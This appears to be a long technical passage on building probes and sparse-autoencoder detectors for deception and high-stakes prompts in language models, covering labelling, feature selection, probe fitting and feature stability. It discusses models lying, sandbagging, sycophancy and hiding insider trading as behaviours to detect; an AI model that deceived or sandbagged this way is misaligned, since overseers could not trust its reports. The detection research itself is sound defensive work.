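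Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex rather than a strategy. A stick insect fools predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell a reflex from a strategy, researchers have to change the situation, such as what the listener already knows, and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

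Role-play creates a second ambiguity. In one MASK scenario, the system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent, and the president asks whether some documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely replied that they were, but it also described the agent's posture and expression as a novelist would. MASK's procedure would count the reply as dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and the larger and newer ones mostly found them implausible. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted this suspicion.

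Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, and it kept to this identity under normal questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. So "I am Qwen" may be a mistake under the first prompt and pretence under the second. The standard recipe also begins both its prompts with "Pretend", so it is unclear whether its deceptive examples involve any intent to mislead.

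Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems and found each of them useful but incomplete.

| Approach | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Such statements are easier to produce | The grader still has to establish the belief and decide how to treat fiction |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | An explicit plan to deceive settles the label | Deception that the model does not write down counts as honest |
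| Fine-tune a model to lie or to hold a chosen belief | The builder gets more examples | The training may create a reflex, or fail to instil the belief |
| Study models that take actions | An action can contradict a statement and reveal a belief | Each action has more possible explanations |

They add that a detector trained on simple cases may work on strategic deception, but that nobody can show this without reliable examples to test it on.

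### Label errors that follow the format

Label errors concentrated in one format can train a detector to recognise that format, whereas random errors mostly just weaken it. Suppose a builder has 400 ordinary conversations and 400 role-plays, and half of each are deceptive. The grader labels the conversations correctly but mistakes 60 of the 200 honest role-plays for deception. The deceptive class now contains 260 role-plays out of 460 transcripts, and the honest class 140 out of 340. A detector that responds only to role-play would have an AUROC of about 0.58 against these labels, even though it does not detect deception. If the 60 errors had been spread evenly over both formats, its AUROC would have been 0.50.

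The labels here behave like Monday's dye, except that if the builder splits the data at random, the test set contains the same errors as the training set. A detector that learns to make those errors then gets a higher measured AUROC. More data labelled in the same way won't expose the problem.

Hopkins and colleagues' experience suggests that real label errors cluster. They first labelled responses with simple rules, then asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to check the labels using the transcripts and background information. This changed about 25% of the labels overall and 46% of those for self-sycophancy, in which a model judges a message differently when it appears to be the model's own. The rule for ordinary sycophancy had counted any switch to the user's answer as a lie, even though models sometimes change answers at random. GPT-5's labels often agreed better than the rule-based ones with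 the researchers' own reading of a random sample, but the researchers say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

### A procedure for collecting the data

The following steps combine these lessons. No study has tested them as a complete procedure.

1. Write down what counts as deception before collecting anything, including how to treat fiction, instructed lies and true statements meant to mislead.
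2. List the kinds of deception the detector must catch, and write several framings for each. Run a small pilot and drop framings whose probes give nearly the same scores.
3. Collect honest and deceptive responses under every framing. Role-plays need honest characters as well as liars.
4. Let the model write the responses where possible. If some have to be supplied, supply them for both labels.
5. Ask the model the underlying question neutrally, several times and in different words. Keep only questions on which its answer is stable.
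6. For a sample from each framing, change what the listener knows or what the model could gain. If the false statement never changes, record it as a possible reflex.
7. Use the same graders and instructions for every framing, allow an "ambiguous" label, and have a second grader check a random sample from each one.
8. Store the framing, author, grader and model version with every transcript. Balance the labels within each framing, and keep some whole framings out of training.
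9. Save the rescaling values from the training data. Run a fixed set of reference transcripts whenever the model or software changes.

If the builder drops every transcript labelled "ambiguous" from the test set, the remaining cases are easier than those the detector will encounter in use. It is better to keep the ambiguous transcripts and report the detector's scores on them separately.

A simple first check is to train a classifier on only the stored framing, author and response length. If it predicts the label well, the design is unbalanced. The same imbalance is the cause when a detector has a high AUROC on the pooled data but an AUROC near 0.5 within each framing, because the detector is then telling the framings apart.

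If honest transcripts from one source score much higher than honest transcripts from the others, a builder should read the high-scoring ones first, because either the detector or the labels could be wrong. Being able to identify the source from the activations is not necessarily a problem, since activations always differ somewhat between formats.

If performance drops sharply on framings kept out of training, as it did from 0.95 to about 0.70 in Hopkins and colleagues' study, the training data cover too few kinds of deception or the detector has learned their surface features. An AUROC well below 0.5 on one source suggests that its labels follow a different definition. If the second grader overturns 5% of labels in most framings but 40% in one, the builder should relabel that framing or leave it out.

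## Selecting features and fitting a probe

Once the transcripts are labeled, the builder must decide which measurements the detector will use and how much weight to give each one. Cancer researchers usually made these decisions separately, choosing the genes first and then fitting a classifier to them. An ordinary probe keeps every activation, so the builder makes both decisions by fitting the weights.

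### Three ways to choose genes

Filter methods score each gene alone and keep the highest scorers. Van 't Veer's ranking by correlation is a filter, and so is the t-test, which divides the difference between a gene's averages in two groups of patients by the uncertainty of that difference. In one common version,

t = (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

where m, s² and n are the average, variance and number of patients in the group that relapsed (1) and the group that did not (0).

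Wrapper methods select genes that predict well together. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the search proceeds in steps. Recursive feature elimination trains a linear classifier on all the genes, drops those with the smallest weights and trains again. Greedy forward selection starts with no genes and keeps adding the one that most reduces the error.

Embedded methods leave the choice to the model. The best known is the lasso, a linear model that finds its weights β by minimising

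prediction error + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + …)

The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and the genes with nonzero weights form the list. A larger λ gives a shorter list.

Wrappers and the lasso should have an advantage, because a filter can fill its list with near-copies of one signal and will miss a gene that helps only in combination with another. Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011) tested this in *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*. They used four breast cancer datasets of 125 to 286 patients each, which shared the same outcome variable (metastatic relapse), array type and 12,065 genes. They produced lists of 100 genes with each of eight selection methods and trained five kinds of classifier on every list. They repeated the selection within each round of cross-validation, so the test patients never influenced the choice of genes.

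With the classifier that did best overall, the t-test averaged an AUROC of 0.66, the lasso 0.63, recursive elimination 0.62 and greedy forward selection 0.58. A hundred genes picked at random averaged 0.62. The results varied so much between datasets that no method was significantly more accurate than picking genes at random. The lasso seemed to be among the best on one dataset, while the t-test led on another.

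Accuracy alone therefore gives little reason to prefer any of these methods, but stability gives a stronger reason to choose the t-test. When Haury and colleagues built gene lists from two halves of a dataset with no patients in common, filters produced clearly more similar lists than wrappers or embedded methods. Only the t-test seemed to beat random choice on both accuracy and stability.

Stable gene lists do not always predict well. Two other filters, relative entropy and the Bhattacharyya distance, compare the whole distribution of a gene's values in the two groups. Their lists were more stable than random ones but predicted less well. Haury and colleagues found that these filters favoured weakly expressed genes with a few outliers. If the outliers all fall in one group, the variances of the two groups differ enormously and the gene gets a high score, regardless of its relation to relapse.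 Most SAE features are zero on nearly every token, so they could easily cause the same mistake.

The best classifier was also the simplest. Nearest centroids assigns a patient to the group whose average profile is closer. Expanding the squared distances gives

|x − μ₀|² − |x − μ₁|² = 2(μ₁ − μ₀) · x + constant

so this classifier is a difference-of-means probe under another name. On the genes chosen by t-test it scored 0.66, compared with 0.56 for both linear discriminant analysis and a linear support vector machine. Linear discriminant analysis has to estimate how all 4,950 pairs of the 100 genes vary together, which is a lot to ask of a couple of hundred patients.

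### Why the lasso picks arbitrarily

Suppose two genes are exact copies and the model needs a total weight of 1 on them. The lasso penalty is 1 + 0 = 1 if one gene gets all the weight and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 if they split it equally, so the lasso does not favor either gene or any mixture of the two. With near-copies, small chance differences in the sample determine how the weight is divided.

*Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves that the lasso tends to choose only one feature from a highly correlated group, and explains this by the order in which features enter the model. As λ falls, the next feature to enter is roughly the one most strongly related to what the model has not yet explained. For example, three features with variance 1 might include A and B, which have correlations of 0.50 and 0.48 with the outcome and 0.95 with each other, and C, which has a correlation of 0.30 with the outcome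 and none with A or B. A enters first. By the time its weight reaches 0.20, its covariance with the unexplained part has fallen to 0.30, and B's has fallen to 0.48 − 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.29. C's is still 0.30, so C enters next, although B is a much better predictor on its own. In another sample, B might have a slightly higher correlation with the outcome than A, and B would then enter first, followed by C.

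A penalty on squared weights, unlike the lasso's, encourages the model to share weight between identical features. Splitting a weight of 1 equally between two copies reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The elastic net adds a squared penalty to the lasso's for this reason, but Haury and colleagues found its gene lists no more stable. *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) still treats correlated predictors as an open problem and proposes varying the penalty from feature to feature, using a ranking of predictive power that takes the correlations into account.

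The lasso remains a reasonable way to get a short list of features for prediction, but it is poor at identifying which features matter, since it may omit a feature only because it selected a near-copy instead.

### Three ways to fit a probe

The difference-of-means probe sets w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average deceptive and honest activations. It has nothing to tune, but it ignores how activations vary together. In the earlier example, u contained deception plus noise, and v contained only the same noise. If deception adds 1 to u and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the difference-of-means probe uses only u and has an AUROC of 0.76. Logistic regression can learn u − v, which separates the classes perfectly.

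Logistic regression chooses w and b to minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))) + λ|w|²

where yᵢ is 1 for a deceptive transcript and −1 for an honest one. The penalty is essential. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred transcripts, some direction will almost always separate the training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. The Apollo recipe sets λ to 10, and both Bajwa and Poesio and Yoo and Skapars kept that value.

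Raising λ also makes the two probes more similar. As the weights shrink, the predicted probability for every transcript approaches one half, so all transcripts count equally in the fit. If the classes are the same size, the resulting direction is the difference of means of the rescaled activations. λ therefore controls how far the probe can depart from that direction to use correlations in the training data.

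Those correlations may not hold elsewhere. If v carries unrelated noise of the same size in a new dataset, subtracting it doubles the noise variance instead of cancelling it. The AUROC of u − v then drops from 1 to 0.69, while the difference-of-means probe still achieves 0.76.

The attention probe has two sets of weights, q and w:

score = Σ aᵢ(w · xᵢ), with aᵢ = exp(q · xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · xⱼ)

Each token gets a score from w and a share of the attention from q. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure in which w gave a high score to the word "jammer" in a prompt, but q put most of the attention on "research" and "purposes", and the probe rated the request low-stakes. The extra weights also need data, and simple averaging beat the attention probe when the training set was small.

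### The best probe changes with the data

Bajwa and Poesio tested detection with all three methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first two methods either average over all tokens or read only the last. The first column shows results on held-out facts in the training format. For high-stakes detection, they trained on synthetic prompts and tested on real conversations. For sycophancy, they trained on subjects such as cities and translations and tested on arithmetic.

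| Probe | Held-out facts | AI Liar | Roleplaying | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | **0.879** |
| Difference of means, averaged | **1.000** | **0.992** | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, averaged | **1.000** | 0.974 | **0.706** | **0.774** | 0.825 |
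| Attention | **1.000** | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

The held-out facts are little help in choosing between probes, because three of the five score perfectly on them. AI Liar is nearly as easy, probably because only the prompt differs, as in the training data. In Roleplaying the answers differ, and no probe scores above 0.706.

Whether the probe averaged over tokens or used only the last one mattered at least as much as how it was fitted. On Roleplaying, switching the logistic probe from averaging to the last token lowered its score by 0.15, while switching from logistic regression to difference of means lowered it by 0.05. Averaging worked better on high stakes, where the evidence runs through the whole conversation, and the last token worked better on sycophancy, where the templated replies differ mainly at the end.

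The sycophancy scores may overstate how well the probes detect sycophancy. Every sycophantic reply agrees with the user, but so do 29% of the candid replies in the training data, because the user was right. A detector that responded only to agreement would have an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 ≈ 0.855 on such data. If the arithmetic set has a similar mix, the best probe barely improves on that. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test for this shortcut.

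AUROC also doesn't show how little these probes would catch in deployment. At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes examples, the averaged logistic probe caught 86% of high-stakes prompts in the training format but only 5% of those in real conversations. On Roleplaying, it caught 8% of the deceptive answers.

### Larger models and more flexible probes

McKenzie and colleagues got much better results detecting high-stakes situations. They trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. GPT-4o supplied the labels. Attention probes averaged 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B, 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on Llama-3.3-70B caught 43% of high-stakes cases. The best language model used as a classifier caught 55%, but the probe used roughly a millionth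 of the compute.

On the set of real conversations that both teams used, Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe scored 0.755, against about 0.96 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Bajwa and Poesio suggest model size as the reason. But McKenzie and colleagues lost only 0.03 on average when they moved to the same small Llama model, so size probably explains only part of the gap, unless this dataset is unusually hard for small models. Bajwa and Poesio also trained on at most 3,000 examples, chose their layer differently and left out the chat template's tokens. Size may also explain only part of the Roleplaying gap between 0.706 and Apollo's 0.964.

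A probe on a larger model can still react to individual words. McKenzie and colleagues' probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors" and stopped flagging it when they deleted "emergency".

More flexible probes have not solved the transfer problem either. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tried several on the open model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. One reduced the activations to two dimensions, for truth and for negation, and another added products of pairs of activations. Across four tests and two layers, the two-dimensional probe averaged 0.48, logistic regression 0.47, the probe with products 0.42 and difference of means 0.41, all below chance. On Gemma 2 27B, the probe with products beat logistic regression, 0.56 to 0.50, so the ranking is unreliable too.

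The layer mattered more in some of these tests, but the direction of the effect varied. Moving the logistic probe from a fifth of the way through the model to two thirds raised its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 when the model lied about itself, for instance about being human. The same move lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 when the model gave false answers to hazardous questions. Tuning the layer on one kind of lie may therefore make the detector worse on another.

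### Finding the directions that transfer

If the activations contain the right information but the probe learns the wrong direction, restricting what the probe can use might help. Yoo and Skapars tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on Roleplaying, which had 231 responses after they dropped the ambiguous ones, and tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading tasks. In one, the model decides whether to admit in a report that it used inside information, and in the other it has to confirm that it used none.

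The team described each response by its position along the top 100 principal components of the Roleplaying activations, then applied a modified greedy forward selection. The weights always came from Roleplaying, but the team scored each candidate component by how much it improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the target task. The search stopped after selecting 8 to 15 components, when no other component raised the AUROC by more than 0.001. The team then tested the result on held-out target examples.

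| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Roleplaying, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on Roleplaying, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on Roleplaying, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target task | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The confirmation task was too easy to distinguish the methods, since the ordinary probe already reached 0.874.

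A direction that transfers well can therefore be built from Roleplaying data. However, the search for it uses as many target labels as training on the target directly and does slightly worse. The search is useful for diagnosis, and the obvious ways of finding the same components without it failed. Keeping the components with the largest weights in the Roleplaying probe transferred no better than keeping all of them, so a builder can't improve transfer by trimming a probe to its strongest weights. Keeping those with the largest weights in a target-trained probe gave a result below chance on sandbagging. One likely reason is that a component can separate both datasets but in opposite directions, so the weights learned on Roleplaying have the wrong sign for the target.

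Yoo and Skapars then tried a method that needs no target data. For each component, they showed GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the eight Roleplaying examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The highest rating was 6, which 19 components got in both of two runs. One of them contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. A probe restricted to these 19 closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the target-guided search on the insider-trading report, but only 25% on sandbagging.

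The judge also gave a 3 to a component that contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of project status, although the search had picked that component for two of the three targets. Either the judge missed something useful or the search found a chance pattern in the data.

These results come from one model, one layer and one training set with only 59 honest responses. The 19 selected components did better than both the 19 with the most variance and the 81 left over, but Yoo and Skapars did not compare them with random sets of 19. Reading a hundred descriptions takes little effort, so the method is worth trying when no labelled target data exist, as long as the builder treats the result as a candidate to test.

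### A default, and when to leave it

For most deception and harm detectors, a sensible starting point is logistic regression with λ around 10, on rescaled activations averaged over the response. The layer should be chosen by cross-validation that holds out whole framings. A difference-of-means probe is also worth fitting because it takes almost no extra work. If the logistic probe does better than it in the training format but worse on new datasets, the logistic probe is probably relying on correlations that do not carry over. For a short list of features, the default is to remove features that hardly vary and then select from the rest with a t-test.

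| Change from the default | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Read only the last token | The label depends on the final words, and the gain holds on a differently built dataset |
| Use an attention probe | Thousands of independent examples, and a gain over averaging that persists when training restarts from different random seeds |
| Use difference of means | Very few examples, a better score on new datasets, or a need to steer with the direction |
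| Select features with the lasso | Cost limits the number of features, and nobody will interpret the list |
| Restrict the probe to chosen components | A gain over random sets of the same size, on a dataset that played no part in the choice |

A fair way to compare two probes is to score both on the same transcripts, resample whole scenarios with replacement many times, and record the difference in AUROC each time. If 95% of those differences are above zero, the change is probably real. This is more sensitive than checking whether the probes' separate confidence intervals overlap, because many of the same transcripts are hard for both probes.

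Time spent on the data will probably help more than time spent on the probe. Natarajan and colleagues found that prompt wording mattered far more than the choice of layer, and McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probes by adding just 32 labelled examples from the datasets they wanted to monitor.

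## Building a detector from sparse-autoencoder features

Cancer researchers choose from a fixed set of genes, but SAE features depend on the training run, so a second SAE trained on the same language model gives a different set of candidates. A detector's feature list can change because new transcripts lead to different features being selected, or because a new SAE lacks some of the old ones. If half of a list would be selected again with a new sample of transcripts, and 55% of features have a counterpart in a new SAE, only about 27% of the list would remain after both changes, assuming the two are independent.

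If two teams use the same published dictionary, they can compare their feature lists directly, much as cancer laboratories could compare gene lists if they all used the same microarray. Even if the teams' lists agree, a different dictionary might have led them to different features.

### Matching features between dictionaries

The numbering of SAE features is arbitrary, so researchers match features across two dictionaries by comparing their directions. Each feature has an encoder direction, which is used to compute the feature's strength from the activations, and a decoder direction, which is the feature's entry in the dictionary. The Hungarian algorithm pairs every feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to make the average cosine similarity of the pairs as high as possible.

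Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs trained on the same text in the same order, differing only in the seed that sets their random starting weights. They called a feature shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between Llama 3 8B SAEs with 131,000 features, compared with 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Training more SAEs kept revealing new features. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

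Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found more agreement, especially between small dictionaries. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one row of numbers. The table shows their results for a Google model.

| Features in the dictionary | Share with a match under another seed | Number with a match |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 470 |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 3,564 |
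| 32,768 | 54.5% | 17,856 |

These percentages are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Peng and colleagues matched only decoder directions. The last column matters as much as the middle one, because the number of reproducible features rises as the dictionary grows, even as their share falls. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries also had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Between dictionaries trained on different text, 26 to 59% of features matched.

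Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory in which a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic features. A small SAE recovers the most common features, and larger SAEs add rarer ones. They found support for this in that features active on more of the text were more likely to persist in larger SAEs. If the theory holds for chat models, small SAEs may miss the features a deception detector needs, since lying is probably rare in the text that SAEs usually train on. Adding transcripts that contain deception to that text might help.

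A convincing description does not show that a feature is reproducible. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's first dictionary responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted where the feature was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1, yet its matched feature in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it.

### A feature's chance of reappearing

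Comparing two dictionaries shows how many features match but says little about any single feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated a probability for each one. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, changing only the seed. They took one SAE as the anchor and counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the anchor feature:

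chance of reappearing = number of other SAEs with a match / 95

This rule lets several features share a partner, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same results. A feature counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and as unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

The team then tested how much stable and unstable features each contribute. They switched features off, let the SAE rebuild the activations without them, and passed the result back to GPT-2. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones, so the team switched off four times as many unstable features. Removing the stable features still worsened both the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more.

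Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Another language model described the features, and it used the word "substring" in 38.9% of its descriptions of unstable features but only 11.3% of those of stable ones. It used "phrase" in 4.1% of its descriptions of unstable features and 32.0% of those of stable ones. Typical unstable features respond to words that begin with "Tro" or contain "cran", while typical stable features respond to reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer".

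A builder therefore has some reason to prefer stable features. However, the damage test averages over ordinary text, so a feature active only when the model lies would barely affect the result. Nobody has shown that unstable features are useless for detecting deception.

### When the subspace is stable but the features are not

Features can fail to reappear even when the SAE has found the right part of activation space. Suppose the activations vary in a plane. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) describes the point (3, 1) with strengths 3 and 1. A dictionary with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) describes the same point with strengths 2 and 1, since 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1). If deception corresponds to the first coordinate, a detector needs only the first feature from the first dictionary but must add the strengths of both features from the second. The two feature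 lists differ, but both give a score of 3.

Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this can happen in training by using artificial activations with known features. They made 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in one shared plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 nearly every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true ones poorly. In further runs, the directions the SAEs learned for this group still lay in similar subspaces across seeds.

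The real dictionaries show a similar pattern. Unstable features occupy an effective 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. The main directions among one seed's unstable features also describe another seed's unstable features well. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a random direction has about 60% of its squared length inside any subspace that covers 60% of the dimensions. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

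Defenders of gene signatures similarly argued that different genes on different lists reflect the same pathways. Subspaces have one advantage over pathways as evidence, because a builder can calculate their overlap from the dictionaries themselves, whereas pathway matches depended on outside catalogues. The comparison is also imperfect because genes that just missed the top 70 predicted about as well as those that made it, while unstable SAE features seem to carry less information than stable ones. Leaving out the unstable features may therefore reduce a detector's performance less than the genomic results would suggest.

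### What stability costs

The type of SAE makes a large difference. The simplest type, ReLU, limits the number of active features by penalising the sum of their strengths, much as the lasso penalises weights. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different values of that number. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. The table gives Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2, with about 60 features active per token. The second column is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

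| SAE type | Variation reproduced | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this table, more stable dictionaries lose more of the activations. The order of stability may not hold for other models. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports the opposite order for a vision model, where in one setting TopK scored 0.90 for consistency between seeds and ReLU scored 0.79. Longer training helps only up to a point, and in GPT-2 the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

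Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the SAE's squared weights. On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the share of live features that reappeared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, but roughly 90% of the dictionary's features were dead. In the version they studied most closely, only 1,699 of 16,384 features stayed alive, so the number of shared features grew much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have much the same effect, but they did not test this.

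They also report that steering with a single feature succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. These rates exclude features that had no usable description. There were 115 of these among the 300 features sampled with the penalty and none among those sampled without it. If those 115 were included and all their trials failed, the success rate with the penalty would be 8.0%, which is not clearly better than 6.3%.

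Pooling dictionaries avoids most of the loss. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the features of several SAEs, dropped near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reproduced almost as much variation as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. When a probe could use only one feature, its accuracy rose from 0.656 to 0.673, but results were slightly worse on two tests of removing chosen concepts. The method also requires computing time for all the source dictionaries.

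### SAE features against plain probes

Stability matters only if SAE features make a good detector, and so far plain probes have usually been better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, fitted to up to 128 features whose average activation differed most between the classes. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods improved results when the best method for each task was chosen on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

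SAE probes gave no overall gain with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes or with wrong labels. They should have helped most in these conditions, because using a few meaningful features might prevent overfitting. They also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", for example, a feature for living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

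In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAE probes on harmful requests, again with Gemma 2 9B, hoping that they would transfer better. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, some wrapped in jailbreaks, and tested on other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. A plain linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the other datasets. Single SAE features could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and handled new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the other datasets. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

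One experiment suggests this happened because the SAE discarded information that mattered mostly outside the training data. Fitting a plain probe to the activations as the SAE had rebuilt them lowered performance by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Harmful intent may also be too diffuse for a few features to capture. The team then gave basic SAE research a lower priority, citing this and other negative results, including Apollo Research's finding that plain probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

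Work published in 2026 has narrowed the gap in places without reversing the result:

- *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts on datasets left out of training. Plain probes scored 0.912 and SAE probes 0.838.
- *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations with known features. Plain probes reached an F1 score (a balance of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.974, and the best SAE about 0.88.
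- *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced an SAE that beat older ones on a standard benchmark but improved only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks.
- *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) came closest to a reversal. An SAE computes all its strengths in one pass, whereas this method searches for the best few strengths for each example. It beat plain probes on six of eight tasks, by 0.2 percentage points on average over all eight, but only on test data of the same kind as the training data.

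Moustafa and colleagues found that SAE features and raw activations performed similarly at detecting deception on Gemma 2 27B. This is weak support for SAE features, because plain probes were a poor baseline in this study. On the other model they tested, plain logistic regression averaged below chance.

Some studies favour SAE probes, and the choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's maximum over all tokens, SAE probes outperformed plain probes that read only the last token on 19.6% of 60 tasks. When they added attention probes, which also read every token, to the comparison, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cautions that the studies also differ in their features and classifiers, so no single cause explains all the differences.

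Google has continued to build probes on plain activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for cyber misuse performed about as well as language models used as classifiers and cost much less to run.

### The case for readable features

SAE features can reveal that a detector has learned the wrong thing. While preparing their data, the DeepMind team found that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected this and other differences in format before training any of the probes reported above, so the plain probe's excellent score is partly due to the SAE. It doubted it would have noticed the problem from a plain probe alone.

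Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a dataset of human-written and AI-written text. A feature for punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They also found this without an SAE, by running the plain probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and seeing that it scored highest on punctuation. The SAE's practical advantages are that descriptions of its features often exist already and that it splits a detector into several parts that a reader can check one at a time. The descriptions can be wrong, though. A feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

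In a discussion of the DeepMind post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these comparisons test the wrong use. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce sparse probes that transfer better than plain ones. He thought the features would be useful when a builder knows about a misleading cue but has no labelled data that separate it from the real signal, because a person can read the feature descriptions and remove the cue by hand. His example was a classifier that guessed people's occupations partly from their gender, which his team corrected without gender labels. He conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. One commenter questioned whether the situation would arise in practice if builders put the same effort into collecting better data.

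Deception may be hard to isolate with data. Marks mentions the difference between a model that states what it believes and one that states what the listener believes, which are hard to tell apart when the two beliefs usually agree. The evidence that removing features by hand improves transfer is modest so far. When Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by relevance and kept only the best, AUROC on shifted data rose by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks. Yoo and Skapars got a larger gain on one of their targets by reading descriptions of principal components, which need no SAE and do not depend on a seed.

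A builder can also combine the two methods by using SAE features to look for misleading cues and a plain probe as the detector. After finding a cue, the builder can balance the data, as the DeepMind team did, or remove the feature's direction from the activations before fitting the probe. Balancing is safer because other directions may carry the same cue.

### A procedure for SAE-based detectors

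When the detector must consist of readable features, the results above suggest the following steps. No study has tested them together on deception.

1. Train about ten dictionaries that differ only in their seed, on text that includes chat transcripts. Published collections may not provide this. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed.
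2. Choose one dictionary as the anchor and match its features to each of the others, with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. Check on ordinary text that matched features are also active in the same places.
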